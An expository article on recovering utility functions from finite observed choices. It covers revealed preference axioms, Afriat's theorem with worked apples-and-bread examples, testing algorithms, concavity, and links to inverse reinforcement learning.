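# Recovering an agent's utility function from finite observed choices

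## Choices, preferences and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each of an agent's options, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. We can't observe this function directly, so we have to infer it from the options the agent had and the one it chose. The agent can be a shopper, a household, a legislator or a computer program. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1930s under the name revealed preference. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes it as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking preferences or utility as given. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began working on a version for agents that act step by step, which they call inverse reinforcement learning.

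A year of weekly shopping trips gives an observer only 52 observations, but a utility function over quantities of just two goods must assign a number to infinitely many combinations. How much of the function those observations determine depends as much on what the observer wants to use it for as on what the observer is willing to assume.

### Rankings and numbers

A preference ranks options without assigning them numbers. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the function u(A) = 3, u(B) = 2, u(C) = 1 represents this preference, and so does any other function that keeps the numbers in the same order, such as u(A) = 100, u(B) = 2, u(C) = 1. Utility in this sense is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. The second function does not imply that A is worth fifty times as much as B to the agent.

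In a cardinal utility function, the differences between values are meaningful, as well as their order. They are usually given meaning through choices between gambles. Suppose an agent can have B for certain or a coin toss that yields A on heads and C on tails, and that it maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If A, B and C have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the toss has expected utility (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as B, so the agent is indifferent. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the toss has expected utility 50.5 and the agent takes it. The two functions imply the same choices between sure options but different preferences over this gamble. Even with gambles, the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

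Economists have disagreed about whether they need cardinal utility functions. Hicks and Allen argued in 1934 for abandoning them to rid economics of the idea that utility measures felt pleasure. But Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, devised formal tools that let a utility function represent the strength of preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts.

According to the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a ranking of finitely many options has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.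 When the ranking is complete and transitive, we can build a utility function by giving each option a value equal to the number of options it is at least as good as.

When the set of options is infinite, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function that represents it. One example is the ranking of an agent that always wants more apples and considers bread only to break ties. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles of goods has one. Continuity means that if the agent strictly prefers one option to another, small enough changes to either do not change that preference. No finite list of choices can show that an agent's preference is continuous, so the observer has to assume it. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) say that without continuity no finite amount of data allows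 any meaningful inference.

### What it means to fit the data

An observation consists of a menu and the option the agent picked from it. An observer learns little from the pick alone. If a man leaves a shop with an orange, an observer who doesn't know what else he could have bought can't tell what he likes less than the orange. In the simplest experiments, the menu is a pair. Chambers and colleagues imagine an experimenter, Alice, who shows a subject, Bob, two alternatives at a time and asks him to take exactly one. In consumer data, the menu is everything the shopper could afford.

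A utility function rationalises the data if every observed choice has the highest utility, or ties for the highest, among the options then available. Ties are allowed because Bob can take only one option, so he may take A over B even if he would have been just as happy with B. A function can rationalise Bob's choices even if it is not something he computes or feels.

The Columbia notes assume much richer data, in which the observer knows, for every possible menu, all the options the agent would be content to take, so ties are visible. A ranking can explain these choices exactly when two conditions hold. An option acceptable in a large menu must stay acceptable in any smaller menu that contains it, and if two options are both acceptable in a small menu, any larger menu that includes that menu must make both acceptable or neither. Even ten options make 1,023 menus, and real records rarely cover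 anywhere near that many.

### Four things "recovery" can mean

Suppose the observer has seen the agent choose A over B and A over C, and nothing else. The following four functions rationalise both choices.

| Function | A | B | C | Choice between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 | B |
| u₂ | 3 | 1 | 2 | C |
| u₃ | 100 | 2 | 1 | B |
| u₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | either |

If recovery means reproducing the observed choices, the job is done, four times over.

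Predicting new choices takes more, because the functions that fit the old data must agree on what the agent would choose from the new menu. If the agent is offered all three options at once, u₁, u₂ and u₃ all predict A, so that forecast is safe as long as the observer has some reason to set u₄ aside. If the agent is offered only B and C, the functions disagree, and the two observed choices give no evidence about which option the agent would choose.

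To learn the ranking, the observer also needs the choice between B and C. With the whole ranking, the observer can predict every future choice among sure options, but predicting the choice from one menu takes only the part of the ranking that covers its options.

That still leaves the size of utility differences undetermined. u₁ and u₃ rank the options identically, so an observer could not learn which is closer to the truth from any number of choices among A, B and C. Learning this requires observing choices over gambles or sums of money and assuming something about how the agent handles them.

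People easily confuse these four. A function that reproduces every purchase from last year may be worthless for forecasting next year's.

One can count the choices needed to identify an agent's ranking. Three options have six strict rankings (rankings without ties). Seeing A chosen over B leaves three of them, seeing A chosen over C leaves two, and the choice between B and C leaves one. Had the agent chosen C over A at the second question, the third would have been unnecessary, because transitivity would have put C above B. Ten options have 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings. Since 21 questions can distinguish at most 2,097,152 rankings and 22 can distinguish at most 4,194,304, no method can guarantee a result in fewer than 22 questions. Asking about every pair would take 45. When the options are quantities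 of goods, there are infinitely many of them, and the observer can only hope to approximate the ranking.

### The agent that does not care

That count depended on the assumption that rankings are strict. With ties allowed, three options have 13 rankings instead of six. If the observer sees all three pairwise choices, A over B, A over C and B over C, only one strict ranking fits, but three rankings with ties also fit: A and B level above C, B and C level below A, and all three level.

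The last of these would have fitted any other choices too, because an agent indifferent between all options has no reason to avoid any of them, so whatever it does is optimal. Chambers and colleagues note at the outset that complete indifference rationalises any observed behaviour, so an experimenter who wants to learn anything must first restrict the preferences under consideration. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of methods for inferring objectives from decisions, notes that a reward of zero for every action makes all behaviour optimal.

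*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that no algorithm can always detect indifference from behaviour. An indifferent agent may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with a definite reward function R would. An algorithm that always detected indifference would have to return "indifferent" for that behaviour, and would then be wrong about the agent that has R. The observer therefore has to exclude total indifference by assumption.

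For bundles of goods, the natural assumption is monotonicity, which means that the agent prefers more to less. A weaker assumption, local non-satiation, requires only that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the agent likes better. This is also enough to rule out a flat utility function, under which no bundle is better than any other.

Non-satiation also makes the remaining evidence stronger. Say apples cost 1 and loaves of bread cost 2, and a shopper with 12 to spend buys six apples and three loaves. Two apples and four loaves would have cost 10. The purchase alone shows only that the shopper likes the first bundle at least as much as the second. But by non-satiation, the shopper likes some bundle very near the second better than the second itself, and could have afforded that bundle too with the 2 left over. The purchased bundle is at least as good as this nearby one,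 so the shopper strictly prefers it to two apples and four loaves.

The assumption that more is better cannot be used where "more" has no meaning. Chambers and colleagues consider, for example, a member of Congress who votes between pairs of bills, where one bill does not obviously contain more than another. They instead assume local strictness. If the agent likes x at least as much as y, this requires that some option x′, arbitrarily close to x, be strictly better than some option y′, arbitrarily close to y. This property rules out indifference among all alternatives and does not depend on quantities.

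### Bundles, prices and the shape of utility

A graph can show the same shopper's choice, with apples on the horizontal axis and loaves of bread on the vertical axis. Each point is a bundle. The budget line runs from twelve apples and no bread to no apples and six loaves, and the shopper can afford every bundle on or below it. Each indifference curve joins bundles that the shopper likes equally. These curves bend in towards the origin, and curves further out represent higher utility. The best affordable bundle, six apples and three loaves, is where the budget line touches the highest indifference curve that it reaches.

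At that point, the gradient of the utility function points in the direction in which utility rises fastest. It is the vector of rates at which the function rises as each of its inputs rises. The gradient must be at a right angle to the budget line. If it leaned to one side, the shopper could move along the line to that side and gain utility for the same money, so the bundle would not be the best one. The price vector (1, 2) is also at a right angle to the line, so the gradient and prices point the same way. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, write this as ∇u(x) = λp, where p is the list of prices and λ is the extra utility from one more unit of money. The equation requires a smooth utility function and a shopper who buys some of everything.

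Suppose, for example, that utility is the square root of the product of apples and loaves. At the chosen bundle, utility is √18, about 4.24, and its gradient is about (0.354, 0.707), which is the price vector times λ = 0.354. Squaring this function leaves the ranking of bundles unchanged, but the gradient becomes (3, 6) and λ becomes 3. An observer who sees prices therefore learns the direction of the gradient but not its length, which depends on which of the equivalent functions is used.

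The square-root version is also concave, meaning that if utility is plotted as height, a plane tangent to the surface at any point lies on or above it everywhere. For example, the plane tangent at the shopper's bundle has a height of about 8.49 at eight apples and eight loaves, while the surface has a height of 8. Apples times loaves is not concave, because it rises ever more steeply (1, 4, 9, 16) as equal quantities of both goods increase. Two functions can therefore rank bundles in the same order even if only one of them is concave.

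Concavity is useful to an observer because a concave utility function never rises above its tangent planes. The utility and gradient at the chosen bundle therefore give an upper bound on the utility of every other bundle, including those far from any the shopper chose.

### From Samuelson to inverse reinforcement learning

The theory began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson complained that economists who claimed to have given up utility still kept "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in their analysis. They had replaced it with the slopes of indifference curves, which nobody can know by introspection either. Samuelson asked what one can say about a consumer from market behaviour alone, and proposed a consistency condition: if a consumer takes x when y is affordable, the same consumer should not elsewhere take y when x is affordable. Historians disagree about how radical this was. In *Not a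 behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) argues that the popular image of a young Samuelson out to abolish utility is misleading, and that he supported ordinal utility from around mid-1938.

Samuelson's condition compares bundles two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle in which x is chosen over y, y over z and z over x. Houthakker found in 1950 that ruling out cycles of every length fully captures utility maximisation. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that both Samuelson and Houthakker assumed the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, which gives what the consumer would buy at all possible prices.

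Afriat dropped that supposition in 1967 and asked whether a finite list of purchases is consistent with some utility function. Afriat's theorem gives a condition that settles the question. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, turned this into a working method and gave the condition its present name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. He aimed to test data for consistency, recover the underlying preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. These aims cover three of the four meanings of recovery, but not the size of utility differences.

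Computer scientists study a similar problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. Russell introduced it in 1998, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and two years later Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward function an agent is maximising when it acts optimally through a sequence of situations. The reward function gives the utility gained at each step. Their reasons were partly practical, since a machine could learn a skill from an expert, and partly scientific, since an animal might also be maximising a reward function. Two of their three algorithms need the agent's full rule of behaviour, while the third works from a finite set of observed sequences. Economists had made the same move from complete to finite data between Houthakker and Afriat. In every case, Ng and Russell found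 a large set of reward functions that all make the observed behaviour optimal, a problem they call degeneracy. To choose among them, they used heuristics that favour the reward function that most sharply distinguishes the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

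## Testing whether some utility function fits, and constructing one

A shopper buys apples and bread in three different weeks and spends 6 each time.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Apples bought | Loaves bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With Afriat's method, an observer can test whether any utility function rationalises these purchases without trying the infinitely many candidates one by one. The observer only has to compare what the shopper spent each week with what the other weeks' bundles would have cost at that week's prices. At week 1's prices, the bundles from weeks 2 and 3 would each have cost 9, more than the shopper spent. At week 2's prices, the bundles from weeks 1 and 3 would also each have cost 9. In week 3, the shopper paid 6 for three apples and three loaves when either of the earlier bundles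 would have cost 5.

### Revealed preference and its cycles

The prices in week i are pᵢ, the bundle the shopper bought that week is xᵢ, and bundle x costs p·x at prices p. The bundle xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to a bundle y if the shopper could have afforded y when buying xᵢ, meaning that pᵢ·y ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ. If y cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict, by non-satiation. In the table, x₃ is strictly revealed preferred to x₁ and x₂, and there are no other revealed preferences among the three bundles.

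Chains of choices reveal preferences indirectly. If the shopper bought x when y was affordable, and y when z was affordable, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, even if z was unaffordable when the shopper bought x.

Utility can't rise along such a chain, and it must fall at every strict step. A chain with a strict step therefore can't return to its starting bundle, because that bundle would need more utility than itself. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) states the three classic axioms of revealed preference as bans on cycles, and the axioms differ only in which cycles they ban.

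| Axiom | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Weak (WARP) | Two different bundles, each affordable when the shopper bought the other |
| Strong (SARP) | A cycle of any length, unless all its bundles are the same |
| Generalised (GARP) | A cycle of any length with at least one strict step |

WARP is Samuelson's condition and SARP is Houthakker's. According to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), Afriat used GARP before it had that name, calling it cyclical consistency.

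To see why pairs aren't enough, imagine someone who buys a kilo of one fruit each week.

| Week | Apples | Pears | Plums | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | pears |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | plums |

This person bought apples when pears were cheaper, pears when plums were cheaper, and plums when apples were cheaper. No two of these purchases contradict each other, so WARP holds, but all three together form a cycle of strict revealed preferences, which violates GARP.

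This can't happen with only two goods. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, report that for two goods GARP is equivalent to a version of WARP that tolerates ties. So for apples and bread, comparing the bundles in pairs is enough.

SARP and GARP treat ties differently. Suppose that in a fourth week both prices are 1 again, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. This costs 6, the same as three of each, so each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other. SARP forbids this, but GARP allows it because a shopper who likes the two bundles equally might buy either.

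### Afriat's theorem

The test uses a square table of numbers, with one row and one column for each observation:

aᵢⱼ = pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)

This is how much more xⱼ would have cost in week i than the bundle the shopper bought. A negative entry means the shopper could have bought xⱼ for less.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Week 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Week 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In this notation, GARP requires that whenever aᵢⱼ, aⱼₖ and so on back to i are all zero or negative, they are all zero. The only negative entries lead from week 3 to weeks 1 and 2. The rows for weeks 1 and 2 are positive off the diagonal, so no path of zero or negative entries leads back to week 3, and the data satisfy GARP.

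Afriat's theorem covers any finite list of observations with positive prices. For each such list, these four statements are either all true or all false:

- Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the data.
- The data satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers φᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each per observation, such that φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢaᵢⱼ for every pair of observations i and j. These are the Afriat inequalities.
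- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the data.

The number φᵢ is the utility of the bundle xᵢ, and λᵢ converts money into utility at the prices of week i. Each inequality requires that xⱼ be better than xᵢ by at most λᵢ times its extra cost at those prices. If xⱼ would have been cheaper, it must be worse by at least λᵢ times the saving.

For the shopper's three weeks, one solution is φ = (0, 0, 1) with every λ equal to 1. Row 1 of the table requires φ₂ ≤ φ₁ + 3 and φ₃ ≤ φ₁ + 3, which become 0 ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ 3. Row 2 gives the same two comparisons. Row 3 requires φ₁ ≤ φ₃ − 1 and φ₂ ≤ φ₃ − 1, and both hold with equality.

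### From a utility function to GARP

A strictly increasing function is locally non-satiated, so the fourth statement in the theorem implies the first. To show that the first implies GARP, suppose that a locally non-satiated function u rationalises the data. If aᵢⱼ ≤ 0, the shopper could afford xⱼ but bought xᵢ, so u(xᵢ) ≥ u(xⱼ). If aᵢⱼ < 0, non-satiation gives u(xᵢ) > u(xⱼ). Around a cycle of entries that are all zero or negative, u never rises and returns to its starting value, so it never falls either. A negative entry would make u fall, so every entry in the cycle must be zero.

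This argument works only if goods are divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who buys one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3). Each time the other good was cheaper, which violates GARP. But if both goods come only in whole units, buying the cheaper one would have left the shopper with 1, too little to buy another unit of either good. The sum of the two quantities is a strictly increasing utility function that rationalises both purchases. GARP becomes necessary again if the shopper can also spend money on some divisible good, even one the observer never sees.

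### From the inequalities to a utility function

Given numbers φᵢ and λᵢ that satisfy the Afriat inequalities, define

U(x) = min over i of {φᵢ + λᵢpᵢ·(x − xᵢ)}

Each expression in the braces is a plane over the space of bundles. The plane has height φᵢ at xᵢ, and its slope in each good is proportional to that good's price in week i. At each bundle, U equals the height of the lowest plane. U is concave because a minimum of planes is always concave, and strictly increasing because every price and every λ is positive.

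Fostel and colleagues check in two steps that U rationalises the data. First, U(xⱼ) = φⱼ, because the plane of observation j has height φⱼ at xⱼ and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other plane is lower there. Second, no bundle x that the shopper could afford in week j has higher utility than xⱼ. Any such x satisfies pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) ≤ 0, so the plane of observation j has a height of at most φⱼ at x. U is never above that plane, so U(x) ≤ φⱼ = U(xⱼ).

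For q apples and r loaves, the solution found above gives

U(q, r) = min{q + 2r − 6, 2q + r − 6, q + r − 5}

and the planes have these heights at the three bundles:

| Bundle | q + 2r − 6 | 2q + r − 6 | q + r − 5 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The envelope returns 0, 0 and 1, the φ values it started from.

No such envelope exists for the fruit buyer. The three strict steps would require φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − λ₁, φ₃ ≤ φ₂ − λ₂ and φ₁ ≤ φ₃ − λ₃. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is impossible when every λ is positive. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) sums around a cycle in the same way to prove that any data for which the inequalities have a solution satisfy GARP.

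### From GARP to the inequalities

The hard part of the theorem is the converse, that data satisfying GARP always have such φ and λ. The proof is short when there are no ties, meaning that aᵢⱼ is zero only when i = j. According to Fostel and colleagues, Afriat's own proof was correct only in this case. They give a simple version of it.

It starts by finding a row with no negative entries. Such a row must exist, because if every row had a negative entry, we could follow negative entries from one observation to the next until we returned to one already visited. That would be a cycle of strict steps, which GARP forbids. Without ties, every off-diagonal entry in the row is positive, which means the shopper could not afford any of the other observed bundles that week. We can therefore give that week's bundle the lowest utility of all.

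Set this observation aside and call it n. The others still satisfy GARP, so assume that we have already found φ and λ for them. Choose φₙ low enough that

φₙ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢaᵢₙ for every other observation i.

Then choose λₙ large enough that

φⱼ ≤ φₙ + λₙaₙⱼ for every other observation j.

A large enough λₙ always exists because every aₙⱼ is positive. With that λₙ, all the inequalities hold with n included. A single observation trivially has a solution, so by induction any number of observations has one.

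For the shopper, rows 1 and 2 are positive, so we can set week 1 aside, then week 2, and start from week 3 alone with φ₃ = 1 and λ₃ = 1. Adding week 2 requires φ₂ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. Taking φ₂ = 0 gives 1 ≤ 0 + 3λ₂, so λ₂ must be at least 1/3, and we choose λ₂ = 1. Adding week 1 requires φ₁ ≤ 0 from week 3 and φ₁ ≤ 3 from week 2. With φ₁ = 0, λ₁ must also be at least 1/3. Choosing λ₁ = 1 gives the solution used above.

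### What ties add

The last step of the induction can fail if aₙⱼ = 0, because the inequality becomes φⱼ ≤ φₙ and increasing λₙ doesn't help. In the shopper's fourth week, the bundle (2, 4) tied with (3, 3), so a₃₄ and a₄₃ are both zero. The inequalities then require φ₄ ≤ φ₃ and φ₃ ≤ φ₄, so the two utilities must be equal. The earlier solution still works with φ₄ = 1 and λ₄ = 1 added, and the fourth plane coincides with the third.

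In a larger dataset, the φ values already chosen may rule out every value of φₙ. Observation i caps φₙ at φᵢ + λᵢaᵢₙ. If xⱼ ties with xₙ in week n, then φⱼ can't exceed φₙ, so the same cap must apply to φⱼ. Fostel and colleagues impose this cap before solving the smaller problem. For every j with aₙⱼ = 0, they replace aᵢⱼ with the smaller of aᵢⱼ and aᵢₙ. They prove that the altered table still satisfies GARP, solve it, and then set φₙ equal to its lowest cap, which ensures that no tied φⱼ exceeds φₙ.

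Dziewulski and colleagues avoid the altered table by sorting the observations into levels. A bundle's level is the length of the longest chain of observed bundles strictly better than it, counting indirect revealed preference. Tied bundles in the same cycle have the same level and utility. Explicit formulas then give each level's φ and λ from those of the levels above. For the shopper's original three weeks, x₃ is at the top with φ₃ = 0 and λ₃ = 1. The other two bundles are one level down, where the formulas give φ₁ = φ₂ = −1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. This is the solution from the induction with 1 subtracted from every utility.

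### Running the test on a computer

Varian's procedure uses an algorithm by Warshall to avoid checking every possible cycle, which would take far too long because the number of cycles grows exponentially with the number of observations. The algorithm starts with an N-by-N table that has a 1 in row i and column j if the shopper could afford xⱼ when buying xᵢ, and a 0 otherwise. Then, for each observation k in turn, it writes a 1 in row i and column j wherever row i has a 1 in column k and row k has a 1 in column j. After N rounds, each covering N² pairs, the table contains every indirect revealed preference. GARP is violated if any 1 in row i and column j corresponds to a case where xᵢ would have cost strictly less than xⱼ in week j.

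For the three weeks of apples and bread, the only 1s off the diagonal are in row 3, and the go-between step adds no more. The data would fail the final check if x₃ would have cost less than 6 in week 1 or week 2. It would have cost 9 in both weeks, so the data pass.

A test that takes N³ elementary steps for N observations needs 52³ = 140,608 steps for a year of weekly shopping. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, reduce this to the order of N², which is 2,704 for the same year. They draw an arrow from i to j whenever the shopper could afford xⱼ when buying xᵢ, and group together the observations that can reach each other by following arrows. GARP holds exactly when, for every arrow from i to j inside a group, xⱼ would have cost the same as xᵢ when the shopper bought xᵢ. They also prove that no algorithm can test any of the three axioms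 in fewer than about N log N steps, because a faster test could also check a list of whole numbers for duplicates faster than is possible.

Passing the test does not give φ and λ. The inductive proof constructs them in on the order of N³ steps, or N² if there are no ties, as Fostel and colleagues show. Alternatively, the observer can give the inequalities to a linear programming solver, as Diewert proposed in 1973. A solver can't handle the strict requirement λᵢ > 0, but multiplying every φ and λ by the same positive number preserves the inequalities, so the observer can require λᵢ ≥ 1 instead. For the 52 weeks, the problem has 104 unknowns and 2,652 Afriat inequalities. The solver has nothing to maximise and only has to report whether a solution exists.

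The linear program also gives a second proof of the theorem. If it had no solution, the duality theorem of linear programming would give non-negative weights that combine its constraints into a contradiction. For the φs to cancel, the total weight on inequalities leading into each observation must equal the total weight on those leading out, so the weights form a flow. For the λs to cancel too, some of the weight must fall on a negative aᵢⱼ. Fostel and colleagues follow the flow from there through zero or negative entries until it closes a cycle. They then remove cycles made only of ties, which leaves a cycle that GARP forbids.

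### What the multipliers mean

If the true utility function is smooth and concave and the shopper buys some of every good, the function's gradient at xᵢ is λᵢpᵢ. The tangent plane there caps the utility of xⱼ at φᵢ + λᵢpᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ), which is the Afriat inequality. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the inequalities as fitting the data to the conditions for an optimum. Prices fix only the direction of each gradient, so the solver can choose its length.

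In *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, Polisson and Renou (2016) call λᵢ the shadow value of spending, meaning the extra utility per unit of money. In the worked solution, a shopper with 7 to spend at week 3's prices could buy 3.5 of each good, and U would rise from 1 to 2, which matches λ₃ = 1. But doubling every φ and λ changes no choice, and even the ratio between two multipliers isn't fixed, since λ₁ could be 2 or 200 without breaking any inequality.

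The data sometimes restrict these ratios. Suppose a shopper buys four apples and four loaves in a week when each costs 1, and two of each in a second week when each costs 0.25. In the first week, the smaller bundle would have cost 4 less, so a₁₂ = −4. In the second, the larger bundle would have cost 1 more, so a₂₁ = 1. The inequalities φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 4λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ + λ₂ together require λ₂ ≥ 4λ₁. This makes sense because a unit of money buys four times as much in the second week.

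Fostel and colleagues use such cycles to explain the multipliers. GARP forbids cycles in which every entry is zero or negative and at least one is negative, but it allows a cycle like this one, where −4 and 1 add up to −3. The theorem guarantees that if GARP holds, we can multiply each row by a positive λ so that no cycle has a negative total. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 4, the total here becomes −4 + 4 = 0. In the apples-and-bread data, every λ can equal 1 because the data satisfy cyclic monotonicity, a stronger property than GARP. This fits a shopper for whom money has the same value every week.

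### Why finite purchases never refute concavity

By the theorem, if any locally non-satiated utility function fits a finite list of purchases at fixed prices, then a continuous, concave one fits too. The original function need not be continuous or concave.

Suppose a shopper dislikes mixing foods, and their true utility is the number of apples squared plus the number of loaves squared. With 6 to spend, the shopper buys six apples when apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and six loaves when those prices are swapped. When both cost 1, six apples and six loaves are equally good, and the shopper takes the apples. The true function is not concave, because three of each gives 18 while six of either alone gives 36. But the number of apples plus the number of loaves, which is concave because its graph is a plane, also rationalises all three purchases.

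At prices (1, 1), the two functions rank three apples and three loaves differently. Under the sum, that bundle ties with six apples, and under the squares it is worse. The purchase can't show which function is right, because it shows only that six apples are at least as good as everything else the shopper could afford. More observations at other prices wouldn't help, since this shopper would go on buying only apples or only bread. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such regions of a consumer's preferences are "shrouded in eternal darkness", a phrase that Polisson and Renou borrow for their title.

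Polisson and Renou trace the result to the freedom to rescale utility. In their example, a shopper buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and likes the bundles in that order. Suppose their utilities are 10, 1 and 0. The bundle (3, 1) is halfway between the best and the worst, so a concave function would have to give it at least 5. But at prices (2, 2) it costs 8, the same as (2, 2), which the shopper chose and which has a utility of only 1. No concave function can take these values and rationalise the data. Utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 keep the same order and remove the problem, because (3, 1) then needs a utility of only 3/8, which is below the 1/2 given to (2, 2). Their proof makes each step up the ranking a fixed fraction of the step below it. Because there are finitely many bundles, some fraction is always small enough.

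Concavity becomes testable once the observer loses this freedom. In an expected utility function, the size of utility differences matters and the observer can't shrink them at will, so Polisson and Renou note that choices between gambles can rule concavity out. Dziewulski and colleagues mention that infinite datasets can too. Concavity can also be tested if the observer sees more than one choice from each budget. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, contrast Afriat, who assumed that the observer sees only one of the bundles the agent might choose from a budget, with Richter, who assumed in 1966 that the observer sees them all. In Richter's setting, the observer would see that the shopper who dislikes mixing accepts either six apples or six loaves at prices (1, 1), but not three of each. No concave function fits these choices, because it would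 rate the mixture at least as high as the other two bundles.

### Budgets that are not straight lines

Shops offer bulk discounts, governments ration goods, and income tax makes an extra hour of work worth less as earnings rise. In none of these cases is the edge of the agent's budget a straight line. Forges and Minelli (2006), in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets*, describe the budget in observation i as the set of bundles x with gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where gᵢ is continuous and increasing, and gᵢ(xᵢ) = 0. With ordinary prices, gᵢ(x) is pᵢ·(x − xᵢ). They set aᵢⱼ = gᵢ(xⱼ) and leave the rest of the argument almost untouched. The data satisfy GARP exactly when the inequalities φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢgᵢ(xⱼ) have a solution with positive λs, and then

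U(x) = min over i of {φᵢ + λᵢgᵢ(x)}

rationalises the data. This envelope consists of pieces of the functions gᵢ, which may curve or bend either way, so it need not be concave.

Rationing shows how concavity can fail. A shopper with 9 to spend faces prices (2, 1) and a limit of three loaves, and buys four apples and one loaf. Later the prices are (1, 2) and the limit is three apples, and the shopper spends 9 on one apple and four loaves. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, notes that we can combine several constraints into one by taking whichever is closest to binding. For q apples and r loaves, this gives

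g₁(q, r) = max{2q + r − 9, r − 3}
g₂(q, r) = max{q + 2r − 9, q − 3}

Because of the ration, the shopper could not have bought either week's bundle in the other week, so g₁(1, 4) and g₂(4, 1) both equal 1. The data satisfy GARP, and with both φs set to 0 and both λs set to 1, the envelope is the smaller of g₁ and g₂. It is 0 at each of the two bundles the shopper bought and −0.5 halfway between them, at (2.5, 2.5).

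No concave function fits these choices, because utility has to dip between the two bundles the shopper bought. The halfway bundle was within the ration both times and would have cost 7.5, so it must be strictly worse than each of them. A concave function would make it at least as good as the worse of the two.

Forges and Minelli test whether a concave utility function fits when each budget set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and has a smooth edge at the chosen bundle. They replace the edge with its tangent line at that bundle and test the resulting linear budgets for GARP. In the rationing example, this means ignoring the rations. The shopper spent 9 each week, when the other week's bundle would have cost 6, so GARP fails and no concave function fits.

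Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, test a slightly weaker property on budgets of any shape. A preference is convex if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them, and every concave utility function represents such a preference. The test starts with all the chosen bundles. If the preference is convex, every mixture of these bundles is at least as good as the worst of them, and so is any bundle revealed preferred to such a mixture. A bundle that is strictly revealed preferred to one of these can't be the worst. The test removes every bundle that could be the worst, then repeats with the rest. The data pass if every bundle is eventually removed, which takes no more rounds than there are observations, and fail if a round removes none. The rationing data fail in the first round because both bundles are strictly revealed preferred to the one halfway between them.

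When a budget's complement is convex, GARP is enough to guarantee a convex preference. Bulk discounts produce such budgets if each additional unit costs less than the one before. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that when price functions are concave in this way, the envelope is also concave.

Once we require convexity, also requiring continuity can rule out data that would otherwise fit. Quah and Tang construct two observations, with (0, 3) and (6, 0) as the chosen bundles, that fit a strictly increasing convex preference but no continuous one. Here (6, 0) must be strictly better than (0, 3), and the line between the two just touches the edge of the budget from which the shopper chose (0, 3). If the preference were continuous, a bundle slightly smaller than (6, 0) would also be better than (0, 3). But some mixtures of that bundle with (0, 3) lie inside the budget, where they must be worse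 than (0, 3), and convexity rules this out. The example contradicts a 2014 theorem by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, which implied that a continuous function always exists in such cases.

### Picking one utility function

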